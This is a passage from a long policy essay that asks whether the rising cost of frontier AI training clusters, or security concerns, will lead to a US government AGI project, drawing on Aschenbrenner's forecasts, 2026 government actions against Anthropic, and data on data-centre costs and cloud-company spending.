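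Revenue could fall short of expectations because businesses are slow to adopt AI. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become its most lucrative customers, but in the Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18% of American businesses used AI for anything, and only slightly more expected to within six months. Legal and cybersecurity departments restrict it, and some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies. A delay alone might keep the largest clusters from being built. In the slowest path that Amodei finds plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and trillions by 2030. Two hundred billion dollars would support three of the $100 billion clusters in the example, but less than a third of a trillion-dollar one.

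According to investor documents cited by CNAS, Anthropic expects to become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030, which leaves time for private funding to fall short. Missing those dates wouldn't prove much by itself. Amodei points out that a developer makes a profit if it underestimates demand when ordering computing, and a loss if it overestimates demand.

Pricing power is probably the weakest of the three conditions. CNAS reports that within months of a leading model's release, a rival usually has a better one and somebody has published a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to one analysis it cites, open-weight models have about 30% of the market, at prices around 90% lower. Most customers might settle for AI that does about 80% as well as the best for about 10% of the price, which would leave leading developers a much smaller market from which to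 recover the cost of the largest clusters. CNAS warns that if followers can copy each new model cheaply, the leaders may see little reason to pay for the next one. Private investment would then stop even if investors still had plenty of money.

Amodei told Patel that he expects margins to hold up because entering the industry takes enormous capital and rare skills. The same is true of cloud computing, where three or four companies dominate and still make money, and he thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He thinks this could change if AI became able to build new AI models by itself and spread that ability across the economy. The companies behind the leaders may also be weaker than they look, since some may depend on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. American developers and the White House are trying to stop Chinese companies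 from doing this without permission.

AI companies can cut prices without losing revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Customers have to use it five times as much for OpenAI to earn what it did before, and they may well, because cheaper AI is worth using for more things. But customers' total spending has to keep rising for investors to get their money back, as Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points out.

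The third condition, the life of the chips, is uncertain because designers release better ones every year or so. Old chips can still serve customers when they are no longer suitable for training the best models, and if demand is strong, their owners may get six years out of them. If demand is weak, customers will choose the newer chips first. The conditions can therefore fail together, because weak demand both lowers revenue and shortens the time in which a cluster can earn it. CNAS warns that companies that underestimate chip depreciation may be overvaluing their data centres.

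Investors may be slow to notice weak demand, because AI companies buy so much from one another. Nvidia, for example, tied investments in OpenAI to OpenAI's commitments to buy Nvidia chips. CNAS thinks such deals can make demand look stronger than it is and spread one company's trouble to the others.

CNAS also considers the opposite outcome, in which one developer gets so far ahead that it captures the whole market. That developer could charge high prices and would have the least trouble paying for its next cluster. It would also be too big to fail, because much of society would depend on it, and the government could hardly regulate it. Bostrom expects large profits and importance to national security to make an AI company a tempting target for nationalisation. A government could therefore most want to control the developer that is best able to do without public money.

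## The case that security, not cost, will bring in the state

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the state will take control because of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expects soon after AGI. He thinks that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He writes that if a company built superintelligence tomorrow, of course the government would step in.

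### Aschenbrenner's reasons

"In some sense," Aschenbrenner writes, "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project." By "security" he means protection against theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect this file against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Doing so would take help from American intelligence agencies, strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical protection for data centres. He also thinks theft is likely to trigger the project, once Congress learns that Chinese agents have infiltrated the companies.

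A company that adopted these measures would be very heavily guarded, but it wouldn't be a government project. Defence contractors already keep classified designs under government security rules while remaining private. Such rules wouldn't let the state decide when training starts or give it a copy of the model. The risk of theft alone would lead to a government project only if companies couldn't meet the rules unless the government took over the work.

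Aschenbrenner's next reason is the chain of command. He compares a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence to one in sole command of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks such a person might be able to overthrow the government. Employees couldn't prevent it by refusing to cooperate, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He trusts courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the special governance structures of AI companies, which he says collapsed at their first test. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. But the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, as Gibbons explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), so moving the decision from a company to the government may still leave it with one person.

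Safety is a more direct reason for the state to control training. Suppose researchers see ambiguous warning signs in a model and want to delay the next run by three months. A company that waited could fall behind a competitor, and Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up if AI were improving every week. A government in charge of a merged project could use part of its lead over China to delay the run. He isn't confident that it would do this competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

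Because of the rivalry with China, he wants Western companies to pool their researchers and chips, build their clusters in the United States and defend them against sabotage. The United States would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Although he doesn't draw out this consequence for the cost argument, a merger could give one project more computing power than any single company has, before the government bought any new chips.

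Aschenbrenner expects Washington to move late and then very fast. In 2020, Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of taking Covid seriously. The atomic bomb project started more slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, so the absence of a project so far isn't strong evidence against him. But his forecast is hard to test before then, because government inaction in the meantime is about as consistent with it as action.

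### A contract, not a takeover

Aschenbrenner thinks the government could work with the companies without nationalising them. He suggests that the Defense Department might treat them as it does Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through contracts or a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the state. Under his proposal, the developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could go back to civilian products. Boeing did something similar when it built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

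Such a contract would probably count as a government project under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, because the Defense Department decides which aircraft to order and takes delivery of them. The government would also spend a lot of public money on it, but only after deciding to take charge.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts the project's orders ahead of other customers'. A priority rating helps a developer get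 scarce chips and electrical equipment, but it doesn't help the developer raise money.

The recommendation rests on concern about the balance of power and contains no argument that companies will run out of money. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind it, opens with the claim that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip that balance. Commissioners gave the press the same reason. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, and that the way to do it was through contracts with companies, as in the Apollo programme. Jacob Helberg did mention a practical obstacle to Reuters, but it was energy, and his example of a remedy was faster permits for data centres (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). The Commission gave no specific plan for investment.

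Its evidence for a race was weaker than its language suggested. According to the chapter's key findings, the United States leads in computing power and AI models. The findings describe Chinese government-led efforts to build advanced models, but no Chinese programme aimed at AGI. Kuiken answered that the United States should assume China would surprise it, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. That may be sensible, but the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in almost any technology that a rival takes seriously.

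### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. Some critics accept his forecasts of investment and capability but reject the prediction. They argue that, by his reasoning, one would also have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity was immensely powerful, spread quickly and became essential to every modern army, yet private firms developed most of it and the government became a customer. The same was largely true of steel, explosives and computing. A state can keep a stealth bomber secret by guarding only the last few steps of production, even though the bomber also needs jet engines and electric power. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the government controls so much of their supply chain.

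The disagreement depends on whether an advanced model is more like electricity or more like a bomb. The electricity comparison had some support in 2024. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, GPT-4 could solve about 2% of the problems in a software engineering test by itself, and 14% to 23% with the tools in Devin, a startup's product. If models need that much help, an army can buy the same model as everyone else and keep its own tools and data secret. The comparison gets weaker as models become able to do dangerous things without much help. It also leaves out the fact that few organisations can build a giant cluster, just as few can enrich uranium, so a stolen model would save a rival the hardest step.

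The government might also seek control too late. If several companies and countries can already train comparable models when officials become alarmed, seizing one project won't give the state a monopoly.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake. They fear that a race for superintelligence could lead to conflict between the superpowers, as Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI*, and prefer research spread across governments, companies and universities. Their argument makes a project less likely only if it persuades the people who would order it, and even a government that agreed a race was dangerous could start one because it expected its rival to do so. Aschenbrenner's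 prediction can make a project more likely, since officials who believe a race is inevitable have a reason to start early.

Supporters and opponents of government control mostly argue about things other than cost. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman calls for public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* describes such demands as a regular feature of technological revolutions and lists safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth as the usual justifications.

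### Control without payment in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree (Vaid, 2026, *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs*).

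The law's reach depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Its best-established power is to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. A demand for the existing Claude without the contractual limits is harder to judge, though the law's broad wording on allocating services arguably favours the government. The most extreme demand would be that Anthropic retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions. The state would then be initiating a training run and setting its purpose, which comes closer to a government project than anything else in the dispute. This demand would also have the weakest legal basis, because companies may refuse orders for things they don't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and forced retraining might violate the company's freedom of speech.

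After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company challenged in court. The episode gives the security view mixed support. Officials were willing to threaten compulsion, but a government preparing to run Anthropic's training would be unlikely to stop using its models.

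A few days later, Altman answered questions on X about the dispute. He said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said no when asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department an AGI. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, was more worried. Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, quotes him warning that companies will bring on nationalisation if they both take white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military. The cause in that case would be political anger, so even a very profitable company could be nationalised.

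The government went further in June. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to keep users from Mythos's hacking abilities, and officials learned of a way around them. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar things (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

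A letter from one cabinet secretary was enough to impose the controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review. Two weeks after the first letter, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos again. Its new letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department then withdrew the controls, and both models returned on 1 July.

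The June order didn't apply to training directly, but it might have affected it if it had lasted, because foreign researchers who can't use a company's best model can't easily help build the next one. The order also counts against the comparison with electricity, because the government treated the model itself as dangerous, not just a secret military system built on it.

An executive order signed earlier that month had already asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement for developing or releasing models, though Mondaq notes that refusing to take part could bring national security scrutiny. OpenAI promised early access within days, according to Lawfare. By the end of June it was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small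 set of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement compulsory preapproval in practice. The administration reportedly settled the detailed terms in August but didn't publish them. In October it was still unclear which models they covered, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

| 2026 case | Public money for training | State decided when training started or stopped | State acquired the model |
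|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act threat | None: the Pentagon was a customer | No: forced retraining was only a possibility | No: agencies had to stop using it |
| Altman's remarks | None | No | No |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | None | No: Anthropic had already trained both | No: Anthropic kept both |
| Voluntary access framework | None announced | No: access comes before release, after training | No known transfer: the government gets access for testing |

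### What a government project would prove

The American government can therefore block a model's release, at least for a few weeks, without paying for its training. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that it can also take control of training without paying for it. Courts might not allow it, and researchers might leave. If the government succeeded, it would have an AGI project that it had not funded, and the project's existence would be little evidence of whether private money had run out.

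How little depends on how likely the security route is. Let *c* be the chance that cost would bring about a government project and *s* the chance that security would, and suppose for simplicity that the two are independent and nothing else could do it. The chance that cost was at work, given that a project exists, is then:

*c* ÷ (1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*))

If *c* is 30% and *s* is only 5%, someone who learns that a project exists should be about 90% confident that cost was a cause. If *s* is 50%, that confidence should be 46%. If they then learn that security concerns would have produced the project anyway, it should fall back to the original 30%.

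The order of events would be better evidence. If the cost argument is right, investors will first refuse to fund a cluster, then the state will pay for it, and then the state will gain control. If the government instead took over a developer whose investors were still offering money, that would support Aschenbrenner's view.

Public spending alone can't show whether cost or security brought in the state either, because government control can leave a company short of money. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn suggested that the order might put investors off. Lost sales could do more damage. The company in the earlier example needed $63 billion of revenue a year to repay a $100 billion cluster, half of it for the $31.5 billion instalments. If export controls halved its revenue and its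 other costs fell in proportion, it could pay only half the instalments and would be about $16 billion short each year. A government that wanted the cluster to keep running might have to make up the difference, even though private customers would have paid for it without the controls.

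## How large the bill could become

The idea of a trillion-dollar cluster comes mostly from a table in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, assumed the largest cluster would become ten times more powerful every two years, and estimated the cost and electricity needs of each one.

### Aschenbrenner's table

He used the past growth rate of computation in leading training runs, which was about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2 (√10). He put GPT-4's cluster at 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to about 10,000 of the later H100s. At $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million, and he doubled this to cover the building, cooling, power and networking. The last column of the table below gives the largest real site for comparison.

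| Year | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Largest real site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | GPT-4's cluster, his starting point |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, about $47 billion, 1.2 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | Fairwater Wisconsin (under construction): 4.5 million, $86 billion, 2.3 GW |
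| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | None under construction |

Aschenbrenner expected a dollar to buy about 35% more computing each year, so cost grows more slowly than computing power in his forecast. Over eight years, that improvement would bring the price of the 2030 cluster down to about $450 billion. His forecast of $1 trillion implies an improvement of only about 22% a year. He called his numbers very rough and expected data centres to get more expensive as developers had to build new power plants for them, but his forecast is still more than twice what his stated inputs give.

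Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was good. Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of capacity for its computers in late November, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's cost at $35.8 billion in August, when it had 946 megawatts, so at the same price per megawatt the larger site would cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had reached 1,037 megawatts and $39.3 billion by October. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That leaves some doubt about which site is largest, but little that Aschenbrenner had the right order of magnitude.

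His forecast for 2028 will probably prove too high. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have 2.26 gigawatts when it is finished in spring 2028, less than a quarter of the power he forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts its expected cost at $85.7 billion. The schedule has also slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* that the site would use 3.3 gigawatts, including cooling, by late 2027. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the 2.26 gigawatts, the site will use about 2.7 gigawatts in spring 2028.

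Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A company could start building a bigger site in early 2027 and still finish it in 2028, but the site would have to be more than four times the size of anything now under construction to match the forecast. Companies have plans on that scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, gives the eventual size of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as 7.5 gigawatts, although Epoch AI expects only 1.6 gigawatts of computing capacity there in 2028.

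Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). It concludes that about 25% of the planned power will be in use. That may be too low, since a site that misses its target presumably still uses some power, but it is a good reason not to treat an announcement as a forecast.

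### Three growth rates

A longer record gives a slower trend than Aschenbrenner's. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading AI supercomputer had doubled every year since 2019. In March 2025, that was the original Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware and a power need of 300 megawatts. If the trend continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and need nine gigawatts. The $200 billion excludes the buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the full price of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. At that rate, nine gigawatts would cost about $340 billion.

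Construction has recently been faster than this. Doubling every year from March 2025 would have produced a site of about 950 megawatts by November 2026, and Colossus 2 was about 30% larger. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the finished Fairwater Wisconsin, 18 months after Colossus 2, is less than twice as large. The table shows how much the largest site would cost at each pace, starting from $47 billion in November 2026 and assuming a constant price per gigawatt.

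| Time for the cost to double | Cost at the end of 2030 | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, as record power has since mid-2024 | $1.4 trillion | Mid-2030 |
| 12 months, as in 2019–2025 | $800 billion | Spring 2031 |
| 21 months, the pace from Colossus 2 to Fairwater Wisconsin | $240 billion | 2034 |

The two faster rates would require a site costing between $130 billion and $165 billion in spring 2028, and nobody has started building one. The slowest rate is based on only two sites and leaves out any project that hasn't broken ground. The largest site in 2030 therefore seems more likely to cost a few hundred billion dollars than a trillion. The bill keeps rising at all three rates, so the first step of the cost argument holds. But the date at which the bill reaches $1 trillion varies by about four years, and none of the rates supports a forecast that the state will have to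 pay by 2028.

Pilz and colleagues also looked at who owned the machines. In their data, companies held about 40% of AI supercomputing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025, as Epoch AI reports. Over those six years the leading machine became roughly sixty times more expensive. So far governments and universities, not companies, have failed to keep up, but we can't infer from this what will happen at a hundred times the present price.

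### What one run costs

If a cluster lasts four years and a run occupies all of it for 100 days, the run's share of the capital cost is:

100 ÷ (4 × 365.25) ≈ 6.8%

That is $6.8 billion for a $100 billion cluster and $68 billion for a $1 trillion cluster. Electricity adds less than a tenth. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the smaller cluster would need 2.6 gigawatts, plus about 14% for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI uses an American industrial price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The staff estimate assumes 1,000 people working on the model for a year, at $1 million each.

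| | $100 billion cluster | $1 trillion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cluster | $6.8 billion | $68 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| Staff | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Run cost | $8.4 billion | $75 billion |
| Capital cost, which someone must finance | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

These sums leave out interest, which on a four-year loan at 10% would add about a quarter to the run's share of the cluster.

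OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion, would cover the training run on the $100 billion cluster almost six times over, but it would not cover the run on the $1 trillion cluster. So at the top of Aschenbrenner's table, a company of OpenAI's present size could not afford even the run, although the run costs over 90% less than the cluster.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, offers a rough check on these sums. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Using all of them for 100 days would cost about $4.1 billion. After the first three months, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the shortest commitment is about six months and $7.5 billion. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just a few months. This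 contract comes fairly close to such a rental, although xAI had built the machines for its own models and wasn't relying on a short-term customer to justify the investment.

If the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027, and that cost keeps growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year as it has in the past, it would reach $75 billion between about 2030 and 2032. That cost would be consistent with a trillion-dollar cluster at about the time Aschenbrenner predicted, or a little later.

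But training runs haven't kept pace with construction. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest known run drew just over 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects runs to start growing again, perhaps only for a while, and points out that the computers for much larger ones now exist. A developer could multiply the cost of a run several times by using more of the machines it already has, without anyone financing a new cluster. Rising run costs over the next year or two would therefore be poor evidence that the capital cost was about to outgrow private finance.

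### Experiments and customers

The final training run is only a small part of what OpenAI and other developers spend on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from stock market filings and published details of the models. At all three companies, most research computing went to other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

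| Developer | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

A follower might be able to skip experiments by copying what worked for the leaders, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Denain and Wu don't claim to have settled the question, because they have data on only three companies and the margins of error are wide. If the pattern at OpenAI continued, a developer that spent $8.4 billion on a final run would spend about $88 billion on research computing in total. For a $75 billion run, the total would be almost $800 billion.

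AI companies also pay for computing to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop models and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. If a tenth of the development spending went to final training runs, as at OpenAI, those runs made up only about 6% of Anthropic's total computing bill.

These other uses make a developer's yearly bill much larger than the cost of its best-known model, but they don't require one enormous cluster. A company can spread a thousand experiments over many ordinary data centres, which it can build or rent one at a time. Experiments therefore add to the total companies have to finance but do little to raise the cost of the largest cluster, which is the part Belfield thought might need a state.

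### Power and chips

Aschenbrenner expected power to be the main obstacle, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this prediction among his successes. Buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years, and manufacturers were sold out through 2027. The obstacle is slow delivery rather than the price of electricity. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, and electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of this. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost would rise by about 7%. A developer can easily afford that, and will pay a lot to avoid waiting. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly.

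A power shortage would slow the growth in the cost of the largest run, but it wouldn't create a need for public money.

Aschenbrenner probably overestimated how much power the later clusters will need. He assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent through 2030, but Fairwater Wisconsin should need only half that. At that rate, his largest cluster would need 50 gigawatts instead of 100. Chip efficiency is also improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which would reduce the requirement further. Fifty gigawatts is still more than twenty times the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

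Chips limit growth less directly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more computing power than Colossus 2 contains. At that rate, Broadcom would need fifty quarters to supply Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030, which has 100 million H100-equivalents.

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power at the largest site has been growing faster, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A single site can't outgrow the world's supply forever, but chip production alone needn't stop the trend this decade. Colossus 2 probably has only about 3% or 4% of the world's AI computing power, and if both rates continued, the largest site in late 2030 would have around a tenth.

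Demand from customers may limit the size of training runs sooner. In an analysis from mid-2026, two researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. As long as that continues, a developer that reserves chips for a 100-day run gives up sales it could have made by using them to serve customers, so the run costs more than the table above suggests. Strong demand would also give the developer more revenue to pay for the run, so this kind of shortage is more likely to limit the size of runs than to bankrupt developers.

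### Better algorithms and linked sites

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Aschenbrenner expected them to contribute as much as bigger clusters, another factor of about three a year. This makes an existing model cheaper to reproduce, but developers have mostly spent the savings on better models, though GPT-5 was an exception. Better algorithms may therefore greatly reduce the cost of the run that first produces AGI without much reducing the cost of the largest run in any year.

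Developers can also link several sites and train one model across them. Aschenbrenner noted that finding power would be a lot easier if a run could use 100 locations instead of one. Microsoft already connects its campuses through a dedicated network so that they can work as one supercomputer, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the company's Atlanta site cost $24.1 billion. Together with the finished Wisconsin campus, it would form a 2.9-gigawatt cluster costing about $110 billion.

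Quartz (2026) reported that by May 2026 OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity across its sites, with an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. If OpenAI built all of it by 2028 and could use it for a single training run, Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year would look much more accurate, but nobody has shown that one run can use so many sites efficiently.

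Linking sites makes it easier to find power, but it doesn't make the computers cheaper. It could raise the cost of the largest run, because the electricity available in one place would no longer limit the run's size. The main benefit to the companies is that different owners and lenders can pay for different sites, and each site can earn money before the next one opens. A trillion-dollar cluster made up of twenty $50 billion sites would need as much capital as one built in a single place, but no investor would have to commit it all at once.

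### What could push the bill up

Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The chips spend much of this time producing the attempts, which uses them less efficiently than learning from existing text. Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run as:

run cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

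They assume that, on the chips the Chinese developers used, ordinary training achieves 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. Suppose a run achieves 25% in ordinary training. If half of its computation moved to reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would cost 75% more for the same total computation.

If reinforcement learning extends a run from 100 days to 200, the share of a $100 billion cluster's cost attributed to the run doubles to $13.7 billion. The owner loses 100 days in which it could have served customers or trained something else, but the cluster still costs $100 billion, so nobody has to raise more money before construction starts. Longer training therefore strengthens the first step of the argument if "cost" means run cost, but hardly affects it if "cost" means capital cost.

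Higher hardware prices could increase the bill. Memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage would make every cluster more expensive. Suppliers might also need to build new factories. Aschenbrenner thought that producing hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of chip plants at about $20 billion each, and over $1 trillion of total investment including memory and other parts. Chipmakers and their investors would have to invest this money before any developer could fill the largest cluster.

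Competition pushes up total spending, since each developer wants a cluster at least as large as its rivals'. It also splits the chips among companies. The five largest AI data centres in late November 2026 belonged to five different companies and had a combined capacity of 4.4 gigawatts. Colossus 2, the largest, had 28% of that. A single buyer with the same money could have built a cluster more than three times as large as Colossus 2.

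## How much private capital can supply

The largest site in 2030 will probably cost a few hundred billion dollars, which is less than the big cloud companies together spend on new assets in a year. But during 2026, that spending rose above the cash their businesses bring in. They now raise the rest from lenders and shareholders, so the second step of the cost argument depends on how much more these investors will supply.

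### Spending and cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a company brings in from its operations before it pays for new assets. Free cash flow is what remains after it pays for those assets (capex). When free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

Moody's, a credit rating agency, expects Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave, to spend a combined $800 billion on capex in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In the year to June 2026, the six companies had $644 billion of cash flow left after paying dividends, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The $156 billion gap between that and their expected 2026 capex overstates the shortfall, because the cash figure covers a year that ends six months earlier. Epoch AI finds that operating cash flow at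 the five largest companies has been growing about 23% a year. If the six companies' cash after dividends grew at the same rate, the shortfall would be about $86 billion in 2026 and at least $120 billion in 2027. If it stopped growing, the 2027 shortfall would be at least $356 billion.

Capex at the five companies has been growing about 70% a year, and on Epoch AI's trend lines it passed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle passed that point earlier, and Amazon was passing it around the time of the analysis. At the same pace, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. S&P Global Ratings is gloomier in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). It expects negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it studied, and no recovery until 2029. Its six include SpaceX instead of CoreWeave.

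Stock market analysts now expect five hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow for fiscal 2026 to 2028, according to a 2 December report by S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI* (2026). After the companies reported their results in the autumn, analysts raised their forecasts for those years by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for cash flow.

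| Companies | Period | Capex | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave | 2026 | $800 billion | $644 billion after dividends, year to June 2026 |
| The first five and SpaceX | 2027 | Over $1.3 trillion | Negative free cash flow at all six |
| The first five alone | 2026–2030 | $5.8 trillion | Capex above operating cash flow in fiscal 2026–2028 |

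Totals like these leave out AI investment by private companies and companies abroad, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out.

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated this spending. In December 2025, Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers' capex to reach $632 billion in 2029, according to Fortune (2025). The companies will probably pass that in 2026. Moody's once expected a group of six to spend $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027, according to Connect CRE's *Moody's*. Anyone who took those forecasts as the limit of private spending would have been wrong within a year.

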